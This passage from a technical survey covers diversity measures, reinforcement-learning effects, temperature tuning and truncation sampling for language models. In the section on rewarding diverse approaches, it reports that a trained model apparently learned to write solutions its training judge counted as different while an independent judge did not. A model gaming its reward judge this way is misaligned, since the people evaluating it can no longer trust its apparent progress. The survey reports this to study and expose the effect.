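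Once solutions are sorted into approaches, the squared-share formula applies to them as it does to answers. *FlowBalance* (2026) uses Simpson diversity, which is one minus the sum of squared shares, on approaches identified by a language model. A more direct figure is the expected number of approaches among N correct solutions. With M correct solutions, of which n_i use approach i, it is

cov@N = Σ_i [1 − C(M−n_i, N) / C(M, N)]

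Each term is the chance that approach i appears in a random group of N, and the reasoning is the same as for the pass@k estimator. If 60 of 64 correct solutions use one approach and four use another, a group of 16 contains 1.69 approaches on average. With an even split, the average is almost exactly 2.

### Counting only correct samples

Wrong samples can inflate most of these measures, and random text would score very well on many of them. Shypula and colleagues collected 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks, from base models and from versions trained on preferences between outputs. The preference-trained models were about 2.3 standard deviations less diverse than the base models by embedding distance. But they were about 1.3 standard deviations more diverse when the measure compared the programs' outputs and accounted for whether the programs ran without errors.

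The result also depends on the denominator. Suppose model A writes 8 working programs out of 32, all with different behaviour, and model B writes 24 working programs out of 32, with 12 different behaviours. B is more diverse per program drawn (12/32 against 8/32), but A is more diverse among working programs (8/8 against 12/24). Shypula and colleagues found a similar reversal, with more repetition among the working programs of preference-trained models. The figure per program drawn is more useful to someone who wants many usable alternatives from a fixed number of samples, while the figure among working programs measures how much those programs repeat each other.

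Comparing diversity among correct samples also requires similar numbers of them, since a larger set tends to contain more distinct items. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) therefore compares decoding methods only on tasks where every method produced at least three correct outputs out of five. This limits the comparison to questions that the model can already solve fairly often and leaves out the rarely solved ones, which largely determine coverage when there are many samples.

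### Do the common measures detect different approaches?

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these measures with human judgement. The researchers counted two correct solutions as different approaches if they differed meaningfully in mathematical tools, problem setup or viewpoint, such as coordinate instead of classical geometry. Seventeen annotators with engineering-related degrees labelled 80 pairs of model-written solutions to 20 problems, with two labels per pair. The two labels matched for 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. Agreement was 91% in algebra but 67% in geometry and in counting problems, so even people cannot always tell whether two approaches differ.

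Word-pair distance and embedding distance were sometimes larger between two solutions with the same approach than between two with different approaches. One reason is that correct solutions share a lot of text, such as the restated problem and the formatting of the answer, which reduces the effect of the parts that differ. Another is that small changes in wording or notation were enough to produce this error.

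To test more solutions than people could label, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort them by approach. Its judgements matched the human reference labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It matched 62 of the 64 pairs on which the annotators had agreed but only 6 of the 16 on which they had disagreed, so its judgements are reliable mainly in clear cases.

They then tested five measures: word-pair distance, self-BLEU, embedding distance, distinct equations, and a measure that compares solutions step by step. Each test problem had at least three workable approaches. Each trial used two sets of four correct solutions, with one more approach in one set than in the other. A measure succeeded if it gave the set with more approaches the higher score, so guessing would succeed half the time.

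All five measures did well at distinguishing sets of solutions that used one approach from sets that used two. Their success rates fell substantially for two approaches against three and for three against four. The pattern held across three models that wrote the solutions, other embedding models and harder problems. These measures can therefore show that a set contains more than rewordings of one solution, but a small rise in their scores is weak evidence of an additional approach.

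### What happens when training rewards diversity

The difference between wording and approach matters in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which trains a model on answers that a program can check. A common version, GRPO, samples several solutions to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Such training can make a model's outputs less varied (*diversity collapse*), so some methods also reward diversity. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards correct solutions for wording or equations that the other solutions in the group lack. Another method, DQO, rewards differences between the solutions' embeddings.

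Lee and colleagues trained two small Qwen models with these methods for 100 steps. They then counted the approaches among 16 correct solutions to each of 150 problems:

| Training | Added reward | Approaches, 3B model | Approaches, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | none | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DQO | embedding differences | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| Hu and colleagues' method | wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
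| Hu and colleagues' method | equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than the model it started from, but the wording and equation scores held up in the runs that rewarded them. Between steps 25 and 100, the wording score rose, and 80.6% of that rise came from greater variation among solutions that used the same approach.

The overall decline is well supported. It appeared in three repeated runs of each method on the 3B model and when Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge. The ranking of the trained models is much less certain. Among the trained 3B models, the version that rewards equations had the most approaches with GPT-5.2 as the judge and the fewest with Claude.

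The added rewards may still be useful. The equation reward gave the 3B model slightly higher accuracy and coverage than plain GRPO in the main run, and Hu and colleagues reported a 6.7-point gain in pass@32 on the 2025 AIME, equivalent to two of its 30 questions. However, these gains don't show that the model has learned more ways to solve a problem.

Rewarding diverse approaches directly did not work either. During training, Lee and colleagues used an open 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to sort the correct solutions by approach, and gave each solution a bonus that shrank as more solutions shared its approach. With one version of this bonus, the number of approaches fell by 18% according to the Qwen judge and by 38%, to 1.43, according to GPT-5.2, which was not used in training. That is lower than the 1.79 after plain GRPO. The trained model had apparently learned to write solutions that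 the Qwen judge classifies as different but GPT-5.2 does not. They tested only one 3B model, but three versions of the bonus gave similar results.

### Do different approaches help?

A further experiment by Lee and colleagues measured what varied approaches are worth when the number of samples stays the same. GPT-5.2 wrote several plans for each problem, and a weaker model generated solutions that followed them. The researchers then formed sets of 16 samples that followed one, two or four plans, chosen at random so that the expected per-sample accuracy was equal. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved with one, two and four plans:

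| Model | Majority vote | Best-of-16 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1 / 62.9 / 64.9 | 67.0 / 70.9 / 72.7 | 81.7 / 84.6 / 86.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0 / 51.4 / 57.4 | 46.5 / 51.4 / 54.9 | 69.3 / 74.1 / 77.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2 / 69.6 / 71.6 | 72.6 / 76.3 / 78.8 | 83.9 / 87.3 / 89.2 |

The gain in coverage arises because samples that share a plan tend to succeed or fail together, as described in the previous section. Suppose a problem has two plans, and a sample succeeds with probability 0.8 if it follows one and 0 if it follows the other. If four samples all follow one randomly chosen plan, the probability that at least one is right is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2^4) = 0.50. If two samples follow each plan, the probability is 1 − 0.2^2 = 0.96, although the average accuracy is 0.4 in both cases.

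These numbers probably overstate what plans would add in practice. The comparison is with 16 samples that all had to follow a single plan, whereas ordinary samples may already use several approaches. The plans also came from a stronger model. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own, going from one plan to four raised the vote from 67.4% to 69.8% and coverage from 84.6% to 86.7%, and the gain for best-of-16 was not statistically significant. The test also included only problems with several workable approaches. The filter for such problems kept about a third of the competition problems it was applied to, but only 9 of 1,319 grade-school problems.

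### Why pass@k does not measure diversity

For independent samples, pass@k on a question depends only on p, the probability that a single sample is correct. A model that solves the question with probability 0.3 by a single method therefore scores the same as one that solves it with probability 0.1 by each of three methods. Researchers still often treat pass@k at large k as a check that training has not narrowed a model. Rath and colleagues argue that pass@k does not measure this difference in methods, and they tested whether that matters in practice.

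They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics in two ways. One was GRPO. The other, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), draws eight solutions to a question and trains the model to reproduce the shortest correct one. They ran each method three times and tested the results on 100 questions with 32 samples each. The changes in the table are from the first to the last test during training:

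| | GRPO | RFT |
|---|---|---|
| Change in next-token entropy | −0.055 | +0.028 |
| Change in answer entropy | −0.164 | +0.091 |
| Change in different answers per question | −1.30 | +0.56 |
| pass@1 | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| pass@8 | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| pass@32 | 96.9% | 97.2% |

All three diversity measures fell in every GRPO run and rose in every RFT run. A version of RFT with a penalty for moving away from the original model gave nearly the same results as plain RFT. Pass@1 clearly separated GRPO from RFT, but pass@8 and pass@32 did not.

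Much of the difference in answer diversity reflects accuracy, since a model that is right more often has fewer wrong answers to vary. When the researchers compared equal numbers of wrong samples per question, GRPO's answers were only 2–3% less varied. Correct solutions give stronger evidence of lower diversity, with a distinct-3 of 0.436 for GRPO and 0.512 for RFT. The gap remained after the researchers cut all solutions to the same length. But distinct-3 measures wording, so it doesn't show that GRPO left the model with fewer approaches.

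The experiment is also too small to show that coverage was equal. With 100 questions, it could easily have missed a difference of two or three points at k = 8 or 32, and coverage was already near 97%, which left little room for a difference. Rath and colleagues therefore added 100 harder problems, on which coverage with 16 samples stayed below 67%. On these problems, GRPO had higher coverage than RFT with one or two samples, but there was no clear difference with four or more. The original model had higher estimated coverage than either trained model at every k, although its lead over GRPO was not statistically significant.

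The direction of the diversity changes may differ in other models. Rath and colleagues note that Jeonghye Kim and colleagues found that GRPO raised next-token entropy in two models with 7–8 billion parameters. The argument about pass@k follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on the experiment's results.

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a 3B model with GRPO. Its pass@32 on olympiad problems rose from 60.3% to 64.4%, while the number of approaches on a separate set of problems fell from 2.30 to 1.79. Some search methods also raise coverage while their samples become more similar in wording.

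### Which measure to use

Coverage measures whether sampling is more likely to produce a right answer, and no diversity score can replace it. Assessing a majority vote requires knowing each answer's share of the samples and whether the right answer has the largest share. The effective number of answers summarises how spread out the answers are, but doesn't show whether the right one is the most common.

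Next-token entropy takes little compute and is useful for tracking diversity during a training run or a change of temperature. Distinct-n and self-BLEU are good for spotting near-copies. The Vendi Score is easier to interpret than an average distance, but on long solutions its quality is limited by the similarity measure it uses. For code, tree distance among passing programs captures structural differences that coverage and measures of wording miss.

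Showing that a model uses more approaches requires sorting its correct solutions by approach, using either people or a model whose judgements match theirs. Sorting up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems cost Lee and colleagues only about $7 per model tested. A second judge is worth the extra cost when the differences are small. A judge used as a training reward shouldn't also evaluate the trained model.

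## What does raising the temperature do?

Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. In 2021, Chen and colleagues measured the coverage of a 679-million-parameter version of Codex at several temperatures. The best temperature was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for 100. They attributed the higher best temperature for 100 samples to greater diversity, but variety alone can't raise coverage, so the higher temperature must also have raised the model's success rate on some problems. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested how far raising the temperature helps, where quality collapses, and whether a mixture of temperatures works better than a single one.

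### Accuracy has one broad peak

In *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, Du, Yang and Welleck (2025) drew 256 samples per question at each temperature from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They ran 13 models on 200 competition mathematics problems and scored each model's majority-vote answer. They ran a second, overlapping set of 13 models on 100 short Python tasks and scored them by best-of-N with a perfect verifier, counting a task as solved if any sample passed its tests.

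For a fixed number of samples, accuracy rose with temperature to a single peak and then fell gradually. Accuracy changed so little near the peak that the best temperature for each model was recorded as a range, which included every temperature with accuracy within two percentage points of the highest. With 128 samples, this range was 0.5–0.7 for Mistral-7B-Instruct on the mathematics problems, and 0.5–1.5 for a Mistral model fine-tuned on such problems. The range shifted toward higher temperatures as the number of samples grew, but only slowly beyond about 32 samples.

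The best temperature also depended on training. Of three versions of Mistral-7B, the one with only general pretraining did best at the lowest temperatures, the one trained to follow instructions at higher ones, and the one fine-tuned on mathematics at the highest. Across all the models, those with lower next-token entropy on the task tended to have a higher best temperature (the correlation was −0.895 for mathematics and −0.777 for programming). Du and colleagues suggest 0.9–1.1 for models fine-tuned on the task and 0.5–0.7 for general-purpose ones. They attribute the difference to specialised models being able to sample less likely tokens before their output becomes nonsense.

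### Why quality collapses

As the temperature rises, next-token entropy grows slowly at first and then rises sharply. Some of this growth is automatic, since a higher temperature flattens any set of probabilities. To isolate this effect, Du and colleagues computed the entropy at higher temperatures along text that a model had written by greedy decoding. The entropy stayed low, so the sharp rise must come from the different text that a model writes at high temperature. After a few odd tokens, the model's predictions become much less certain.

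They built a simple simulation of how this could happen. Its vocabulary has 10 proper tokens, with logits scattered around 0, and 30,000 improper ones, each with a logit of −10. If all the proper logits were exactly 0, the chance of drawing an improper token would be

30,000·e^(−10/T) / (10 + 30,000·e^(−10/T))

This comes to 0.0006% at T = 0.5, 0.19% at T = 0.7 and 12% at T = 1. Each improper token remains very unlikely, but there are 3,000 times as many of them as proper ones.

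The simulation then makes errors compound. Each improper token raises the chance of another from p to 1 − (1−p)^α, where α is greater than 1, and each proper token lowers it from p to p^α, though never below its starting value. With α = 2 and a starting chance of 12%, three improper tokens in a row raise the chance to 23%, 40% and then 64%, so another error is more likely than not. With a starting chance of 0.19%, three in a row raise it only to 1.5%, so the text nearly always recovers.

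In the simulation, the share of improper tokens climbs quickly just past the temperature at which entropy starts to rise sharply. The simulation assumes that errors compound, so it can't prove that they do in real models. The comparison with greedy text is better evidence. The simulation also leaves out cases where a wrong token has a high probability. A higher temperature can help in those cases by moving probability away from the wrong token.

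### Choosing a temperature without an answer key

The sudden rise in entropy is useful because anyone can measure it without knowing the right answers. Du and colleagues turned it into an algorithm called TURN:

1. List candidate temperatures at steps of 0.1, starting from zero.
2. Pick a random question from the task, generate one sample at each temperature, and record each sample's average next-token entropy.
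3. Repeat this many times and average the entropies at each temperature.
4. Take the logarithm of these averages and find the lowest temperature at which the curve bends upwards (its second derivative turns positive). This is the *entropy turning point*.
5. Use that temperature for a majority vote, or add 0.1 for best-of-N.

On a logarithmic scale, equal steps mean equal percentage growth, so the turning point is the temperature where the percentage growth in entropy starts to increase. Suppose the entropy at temperatures from 0.4 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1, is 0.20, 0.26, 0.32, 0.38, 0.46 and 0.70. It grows by 30%, 23%, 19%, 21% and 52%. TURN picks 0.7 because the growth is 19% from 0.6 to 0.7 and rises to 21% from 0.7 to 0.8.

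The temperature TURN selected fell inside the two-point range for 12 of the 13 models on mathematics and 11 of the 13 on programming. On average, it scored 0.32 points below the best temperature tested on mathematics and 0.59 points below on programming. The best fixed temperature for each task lost 0.8 points on mathematics (at 0.7) and 0.9 on programming (at 0.9). One question is worth half a point on the mathematics test and a full point on the programming test, so TURN's advantage is about one question per model or less. However, TURN doesn't require the correct answers, which were needed to choose the fixed temperatures. It also needs few samples. For one Llama model, 40 at each temperature were enough to come within 0.2 points of the model's best result.

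TURN doesn't take the number of samples as an input, so it gives the same temperature for 4 samples as for 1,000. The figures above are all for 128 samples.

### Why best-of-N tolerates a higher temperature

A few ruined samples do less harm to best-of-N than to voting, because best-of-N needs only one correct sample if the verifier is perfect. On the mathematics problems, Du and colleagues found that the midpoint of the best temperature range averaged 0.777 for best-of-N and 0.685 for voting. TURN adds 0.1 to the temperature for best-of-N because of this gap of 0.092. The adjustment also helped on programming problems, where removing it raised TURN's average loss from about half a point to 1.1 points, which is worse than the loss from a fixed temperature of 0.9.

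The gap is small compared with the differences between models, whose midpoints for the vote ranged from 0.3 to 1.1. It also assumes a verifier that makes no mistakes. *CarBoN* (Tang, Chen and Cavallaro, 2025) used a trained reward model as the verifier, tested temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6 on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and found that 0.8 worked best overall.

One method adjusts the sampling settings for each question. It draws some samples at the usual temperature, uses the ones that a reward model scores highest to fit a new temperature and a shift in the logits, and draws the remaining samples with those settings. On a set of 500 competition problems, 64 samples drawn this way did at least as well as 256 ordinary ones for all four models compared. The shift in the logits also changes which tokens are most likely, so the result can't be attributed to temperature alone.

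### Pooling samples from twelve temperatures

If questions differ in their best temperature, samples from several temperatures might solve more of them. Wu and colleagues tested this on four Qwen3 models, drawing 1,024 samples per question at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy sample. Besides mathematics, they used LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and Hi-ToM, which has stories about what each character believes the others believe. The table gives coverage in percent with 1,024 samples at T = 0.6, followed by coverage with all the samples pooled:

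| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500, hardest level | LiveCodeBench | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23.3 / 30.0 | 20.0 / 36.7 | 88.1 / 94.0 | 25.7 / 31.4 | 71.5 / 82.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.3 / 50.0 | 46.7 / 50.0 | 92.5 / 95.5 | 29.7 / 35.4 | 37.0 / 55.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.7 / 76.7 | 60.0 / 73.3 | 95.5 / 98.5 | 36.0 / 40.0 | 83.0 / 92.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.3 / 80.0 | 60.0 / 66.7 | 97.0 / 97.8 | 32.6 / 40.0 | 93.0 / 95.5 |

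The average gain is 7.3 points. Each AIME has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. Qwen3-4B gained 13.3 points on the 2025 contest, which means it solved four more questions.

The pooled figure also comes from 12 times as many samples, which would raise coverage even if temperature made no difference. Suppose a model has a 1 in 2,000 chance of solving a question with each sample, at every temperature. Its chance of solving the question at least once is then 40% with 1,024 samples and 99.8% with 12,288.

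Wu and colleagues checked for this with Qwen3-4B on the 2025 AIME, drawing 13,312 samples per question at a single temperature, 0.7. After they removed the lucky guesses described earlier, the samples beyond the first 1,024 solved no new questions. Pooling samples across temperatures solved two more questions, a gain of 6.67 points. This is the best evidence in the study that temperature itself matters, but it rests on two questions and one model. The result also suggests that about half of the 13.3-point gain in the table would have come from using 0.7 instead of 0.6.

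One example problem is to count the zeros of sin(7π sin 5x) for x between 0 and 2π. At T = 0.7, two of 1,024 samples solved it by reducing the condition to sin 5x = k/7 for whole numbers k from −7 to 7 and counting the solutions for each k. At T = 0.9, none solved it, and typical attempts listed approximate crossing points instead. The higher temperature may have caused this difference, but chance could also explain it. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a run of 1,024 samples would still contain no success about 13.5% of the time.

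Average accuracy hardly changed with temperature in these experiments because most of the questions included in the average were easy enough for the models to solve at any temperature.

### A vote that decides when to stop

Sampling at 12 temperatures is wasteful on easy questions, so Wu and colleagues added a rule for stopping early. In each round, the model generates one more sample per question at every temperature. Sampling stops for a question once the same answer has at least 80% of the votes at every temperature. Wu and colleagues use this vote only to identify easy questions, not to choose an answer.

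They also left out temperatures from 0.1 to 0.3, because higher temperatures already solved the questions that these could solve. Together, the two changes reduced computation by 27% to 46%, depending on the model, and pooled coverage stayed the same on AIME, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench. Leaving out three of the 12 temperatures saves 25% by itself. That is the entire saving for the smallest model on AIME, where the stopping rule apparently never took effect.

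On Hi-ToM, the rule lowered coverage for Qwen3-1.7B from 55% to 42%, losing most of the gain from pooling. A model's answers can agree at every temperature and still be wrong, and the rule then ends the search before a rarer correct answer turns up.

Some methods discard samples with high entropy, where the model was uncertain, on the assumption that they are probably wrong. Wu and colleagues tested this by computing each sample's average entropy from the model's unscaled probabilities, so the temperature setting didn't enter the formula. On an easy AIME question at T = 1, correct samples clearly had lower entropy than incorrect ones. On a hard question with only two correct samples out of 1,024, the correct ones did not reliably have low entropy. Two samples are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that an entropy filter can discard the only correct samples.

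### How each question responds to temperature

Orly and colleagues measured each question's success rate at many temperatures and call the resulting curve its *temperature profile*. They tested four models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on LiveCodeBench, MATH-500 and Hi-ToM, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures.

At temperature zero, the model always gives the same answer, called the greedy answer, so its success rate on a question is either 0 or 1. At very high temperatures, the output degenerates and the rate approaches zero. For nearly every question, the success rate either started at 1 and declined as the temperature rose, because the greedy answer was right, or started at 0, rose to a peak and then fell, because the greedy answer was wrong. Some questions of the second kind are easy and peak at a temperature very close to zero, because a little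 randomness is enough to avoid the wrong greedy answer. The fitted curves can have only one peak by construction, but the researchers report that few questions departed from this pattern, and that chance could explain most of those departures.

The choice of temperature matters more for harder questions. The study measures a question's hardness as the number of samples needed for a 63% chance of success at that question's best temperature. It defines the *efficient range* as the temperatures at which the success rate is at least half of its peak. This range narrowed as hardness grew, but only in proportion to the logarithm of hardness.

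The best temperature also tended to be higher for harder questions. On Hi-ToM, leaving out questions whose best temperature was near zero, the average best temperature for GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, rose from 0.93 for the easiest questions to 1.50 for the hardest. On MATH-500, it rose for three models but fell for Qwen3-8B, from 1.14 to 0.99.

### The best temperature for each number of samples

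Since larger budgets make harder questions matter more, the best single temperature should usually rise with the number of samples. The table shows the best temperature that Orly and colleagues found for 1, 16, 256 and 1,024 samples:

| Model | LiveCodeBench | MATH-500 | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7 / 0.7 / 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.9 / 1.0 | 1.05 / 1.2 / 1.5 / 1.575 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.3 / 0.8 / 0.9 / 1.0 | 0.2 / 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.7 | 1.425 / 1.575 / 1.8 / 1.875 |
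| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 / 1.2 / 1.1 / 1.3 | 0.9 / 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 2.5 / 3.0 / 3.0 / 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.9 / 0.8 / 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.2 / 0.8 / 1.0 / 1.2 | 1.125 / 1.275 / 1.5 / 1.575 |

In ten of the twelve cases, the best temperature is higher for 1,024 samples than for one. In the other two, it is the same for both. The old Codex result therefore holds for most of these newer models, but not all.

The Hi-ToM temperatures are unusually high, partly because the researchers kept only questions that a model got right less than 30% of the time at its best temperature. Guessing may also contribute. A high temperature spreads a model's answers over more of the 15 options, and 16 random guesses would include the right option 67% of the time.

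The next table shows how the coverage of Mistral 7B Instruct on LiveCodeBench, in percent, varies with temperature. It includes only the 359 of 975 problems that the model solved at least once in 1,000 attempts at some temperature, so coverage of the whole benchmark would be much lower.

| Setting | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples | 512 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.3 | 18.6 | 38.0 | 55.3 | 66.0 |
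| T = 0.8 | 16.4 | 47.5 | 73.9 | 87.9 |
| T = 1.0 | 14.3 | 46.6 | 73.9 | 89.1 |
| T = 1.5 | 5.2 | 27.3 | 50.9 | 65.9 |
| Even split over 16 temperatures | – | 41.9 | 67.8 | 83.3 |
| Best split, on held-out questions | 18.6 | 47.5 | 74.4 | 89.0 |

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowers this model's per-sample accuracy by about four points and raises its coverage with 512 samples by 23 points. The trade-off is even more favourable for Qwen3-8B. Between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.1, its per-sample accuracy falls from 58.5% to 57.2%, while its coverage with 512 samples rises from 75.4% to 95.6%. Raising the temperature too far lowers both measures, as the row for 1.5 shows.

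### Splitting the samples between temperatures

The "best split" in the table comes from a calculation. Let p_ij be the success rate on question i at temperature j, and let K_j be the number of samples drawn at that temperature. The expected share of questions left unsolved is

average over questions i of Π_j (1 − p_ij)^(K_j)

where Π_j means multiplying over all the temperatures. The best split is the set of K_j that makes this as small as possible while adding up to the total budget K. If the K_j may be fractions, the problem is convex, which means that a standard solver can find the true minimum, and the researchers then searched the whole numbers nearby. To test a split fairly, they left out one question, chose the split using the others, scored it on the missing question, and repeated this for every question.

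The best split of samples across several temperatures beat any single temperature by about 10% at some budgets when that temperature had to stay the same for every budget. This advantage almost disappeared when the single temperature could change with the budget. On LiveCodeBench, the split then gained at most half a point over the best single temperature at any budget up to 512 samples, even when both were scored on the questions used to choose them. On held-out questions, the split could do slightly worse. With 512 samples from Qwen3-0.6B, it reached 83.7% and the single temperature reached 84.6%, probably because 85 questions are too few to fit a mixture well.

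An example with two questions shows why splitting samples between temperatures gains so little. Suppose each question has a success rate of 0.2 at its own best temperature and zero at the other's, and each gets ten samples. Nobody knows in advance which temperature suits which question, so the samples are split evenly, and each question gets five at its best temperature and five that always fail. The chance of solving each question is then 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67.

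If a temperature in between gives both questions a success rate of 0.12, all ten samples are useful, and the chance that at least one succeeds on a given question is 1 − 0.88^10 = 0.72. This is better than the split, even though each sample is much less likely to succeed than at the question's own best temperature. If the rate in between is only 0.08, the chance is 1 − 0.92^10 = 0.57, and the split is better.

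The two options are equal when (1 − p)² = 0.8, which gives p = 0.106, just over half of the peak rate. The number of samples cancels out, so this threshold is the same for any even budget. Real profiles don't drop to zero, which helps the split a little. If both profiles are bell-shaped curves of equal width that cross at 0.12, each question keeps a success rate of about 0.026 at the other's best temperature, and the split's chance of solving each question rises to 0.71. Orly and colleagues calculate that the threshold for such curves is about 61% of the peak instead of just over half.

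Splitting the samples across temperatures therefore helps only when the questions have efficient ranges that barely overlap. Questions of very different hardness may well have such ranges, but they seldom affect the result at the same number of samples. The result depends mainly on questions whose hardness is close to the number of samples, and those usually share a good temperature. On Hi-ToM, a single temperature fell within the efficient range of at least 83% of the questions in every hardness band. Among the hardest MATH-500 questions, that share fell as low as 33–67%, depending on the model.

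### Do the two studies disagree?

Wu and colleagues found a sizeable gain from using many temperatures, while Orly and colleagues found almost none. Both agree that the best temperature varies by question and that harder questions have fewer good temperatures in common. The studies differ mainly in what they compared. Wu and colleagues measured their 7.3-point gain by comparing 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.6 with about 12 times as many samples spread over the whole temperature range. Orly and colleagues used the same total number of samples for both methods and tuned the single temperature for that total.

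Their even split looks weak partly because it included very high temperatures, up to 4.2 for Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench, where the model almost never succeeds. An even split over Wu and colleagues' range of 0.1 to 1.2 would waste fewer samples. It still couldn't beat the best split on the questions used to choose that split, and the best split was barely better than a single tuned temperature.

The newer study stops at 1,024 samples and leaves out every question with a peak success rate below 0.1%, so it doesn't show what happens with 12,000 samples on nearly impossible questions. Some of the extra questions that Wu and colleagues solved had only one or two correct samples in a thousand. For budgets of up to about 1,000 samples, the evidence favours one temperature tuned to the budget. Spreading the samples across temperatures is a reasonable precaution for much larger budgets with a reliable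 verifier, though the evidence for it is weaker.

The studies also differ on whether hard questions need high temperatures. Wu and colleagues found no consistent advantage for high temperatures across the 60 AIME questions, but Orly and colleagues found a slight upward trend in most of their data.

### Does a tuned temperature carry over to other questions?

Tuning the temperature requires questions with known answers, which may be easier or harder than the ones a user cares about. To test how much this matters, Orly and colleagues divided their benchmarks into natural groups, such as algebra problems or the hardest level, and compared the temperature tuned on the whole benchmark with the best one for each group. Compared with the best temperature, the whole-benchmark temperature reduced a group's coverage by at least 10% in only 15 of 2,688 cases, all with four samples or fewer. It reduced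 coverage by at least 1% in about an eighth of the cases.

Raising the temperature for harder groups of questions turned out to be a poor rule. In the 1,526 cases where a group differed from the whole benchmark in both its typical hardness and its best temperature, the best temperature differed in the expected direction 807 times, or 53%, which is little better than chance. The number of samples is a better guide to temperature than the apparent difficulty of the questions. Without labelled questions, TURN gives a starting point, and splitting the samples evenly over moderate temperatures avoids the worst choices.

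### Evidence from long reasoning

These results all come from models with at most 20 billion parameters, and Orly and colleagues leave tests on state-of-the-art systems to future work. On MATH-500 and Hi-ToM, they also turned off the Qwen3 models' long reasoning mode, had GPT-OSS 20B start directly with its answer, and capped every sample at 4,096 tokens or fewer. Current reasoning models write much longer traces, which give them more chances to make an error but also more chances to notice and correct it. We therefore can't infer from these experiments whether the best temperature for those models would be higher or lower.

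In one test with long traces, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B up to 96,000 tokens per sample on the 2025 AIME and compared it with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning. They ran Polaris at T = 1.4, the setting its developers recommend, which fits the earlier finding that specialised models tolerate higher temperatures. When sampled at a single temperature, Qwen3-4B never quite matched Polaris. With samples pooled from temperatures between 0 and 1.4, it solved 27 of the 30 questions, as many as Polaris, and both models missed two of the same questions.

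## Do other ways of choosing the next token do better?

Truncation rules remove unlikely tokens before each draw, so raising the temperature mainly spreads probability over plausible ones. Other methods draw samples that depend on one another, or favour solutions that are probable as a whole.

### Four truncation rules

- *Top-k* keeps the k most likely tokens.
- *Top-p* adds tokens in order of probability until their total reaches p.
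- *Min-p* keeps every token that is at least a set fraction as likely as the most likely one.
- *Epsilon* keeps every token whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, ε.

The program then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. For example, a vocabulary might have four sensible tokens, A to D, and 1,000 nonsense tokens. At T = 1, the nonsense tokens have a combined probability of 0.02.

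| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | 0.831, 0.144, 0.023, 0.002 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.03 | 0.124, 0.080, 0.051, 0.028 |
| All nonsense tokens together | below 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.717 |
| Top-k (k = 3) keeps | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Top-p (p = 0.9) keeps | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C, D and 861 nonsense tokens |
| Min-p (0.1) keeps | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |
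| Epsilon (0.05) keeps | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C |

At T = 2, plain sampling draws a nonsense token 72% of the time. Top-p barely helps (69%), because it keeps adding tokens until their total probability reaches 90%. The other three rules remove all the nonsense tokens. Since one nonsense token tends to lead to more, these rules should allow a higher temperature with less damage.

Each rule still has a weakness. Top-k keeps the same number of tokens whether the model is nearly certain or has many good options. Epsilon fails at T = 3, where even A has a probability of 0.029, so no token passes the threshold. The program then falls back on the most likely token, and the output stops varying. Min-p becomes looser as the temperature rises. At T = 2, min-p with a fraction of 0.1 keeps tokens that were at least 1/100 as likely as A at T = 1. At T = 3, it keeps those that were at least 1/1,000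 as likely. The nonsense tokens were each 1/30,000 as likely as A at T = 1, so they all return at once when the temperature passes about 4.5.

The result also depends on whether the program applies the temperature before or after truncating. The table shows the results of applying it first. If the program truncates at T = 1 and then applies the temperature, all four rules keep A, B and C, and the nonsense stays excluded at any temperature.

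Truncation can also limit coverage. If every correct solution needs a token that the rule removes, the model's chance of solving the question is zero, however many samples it draws.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p as a way to keep text both varied and coherent at high temperatures. They tested it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The table shows the accuracy of Mistral 7B, in percent, with plain sampling, top-p and min-p:

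| Temperature | GPQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27.2 / 29.0 / 29.2 | 29.6 / 36.1 / 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 22.8 / 25.0 / 25.9 | 17.5 / 27.7 / 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 25.2 / 24.8 / 28.1 | 0.0 / 0.7 / 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 5.8 / 6.5 / 26.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 6.2 |
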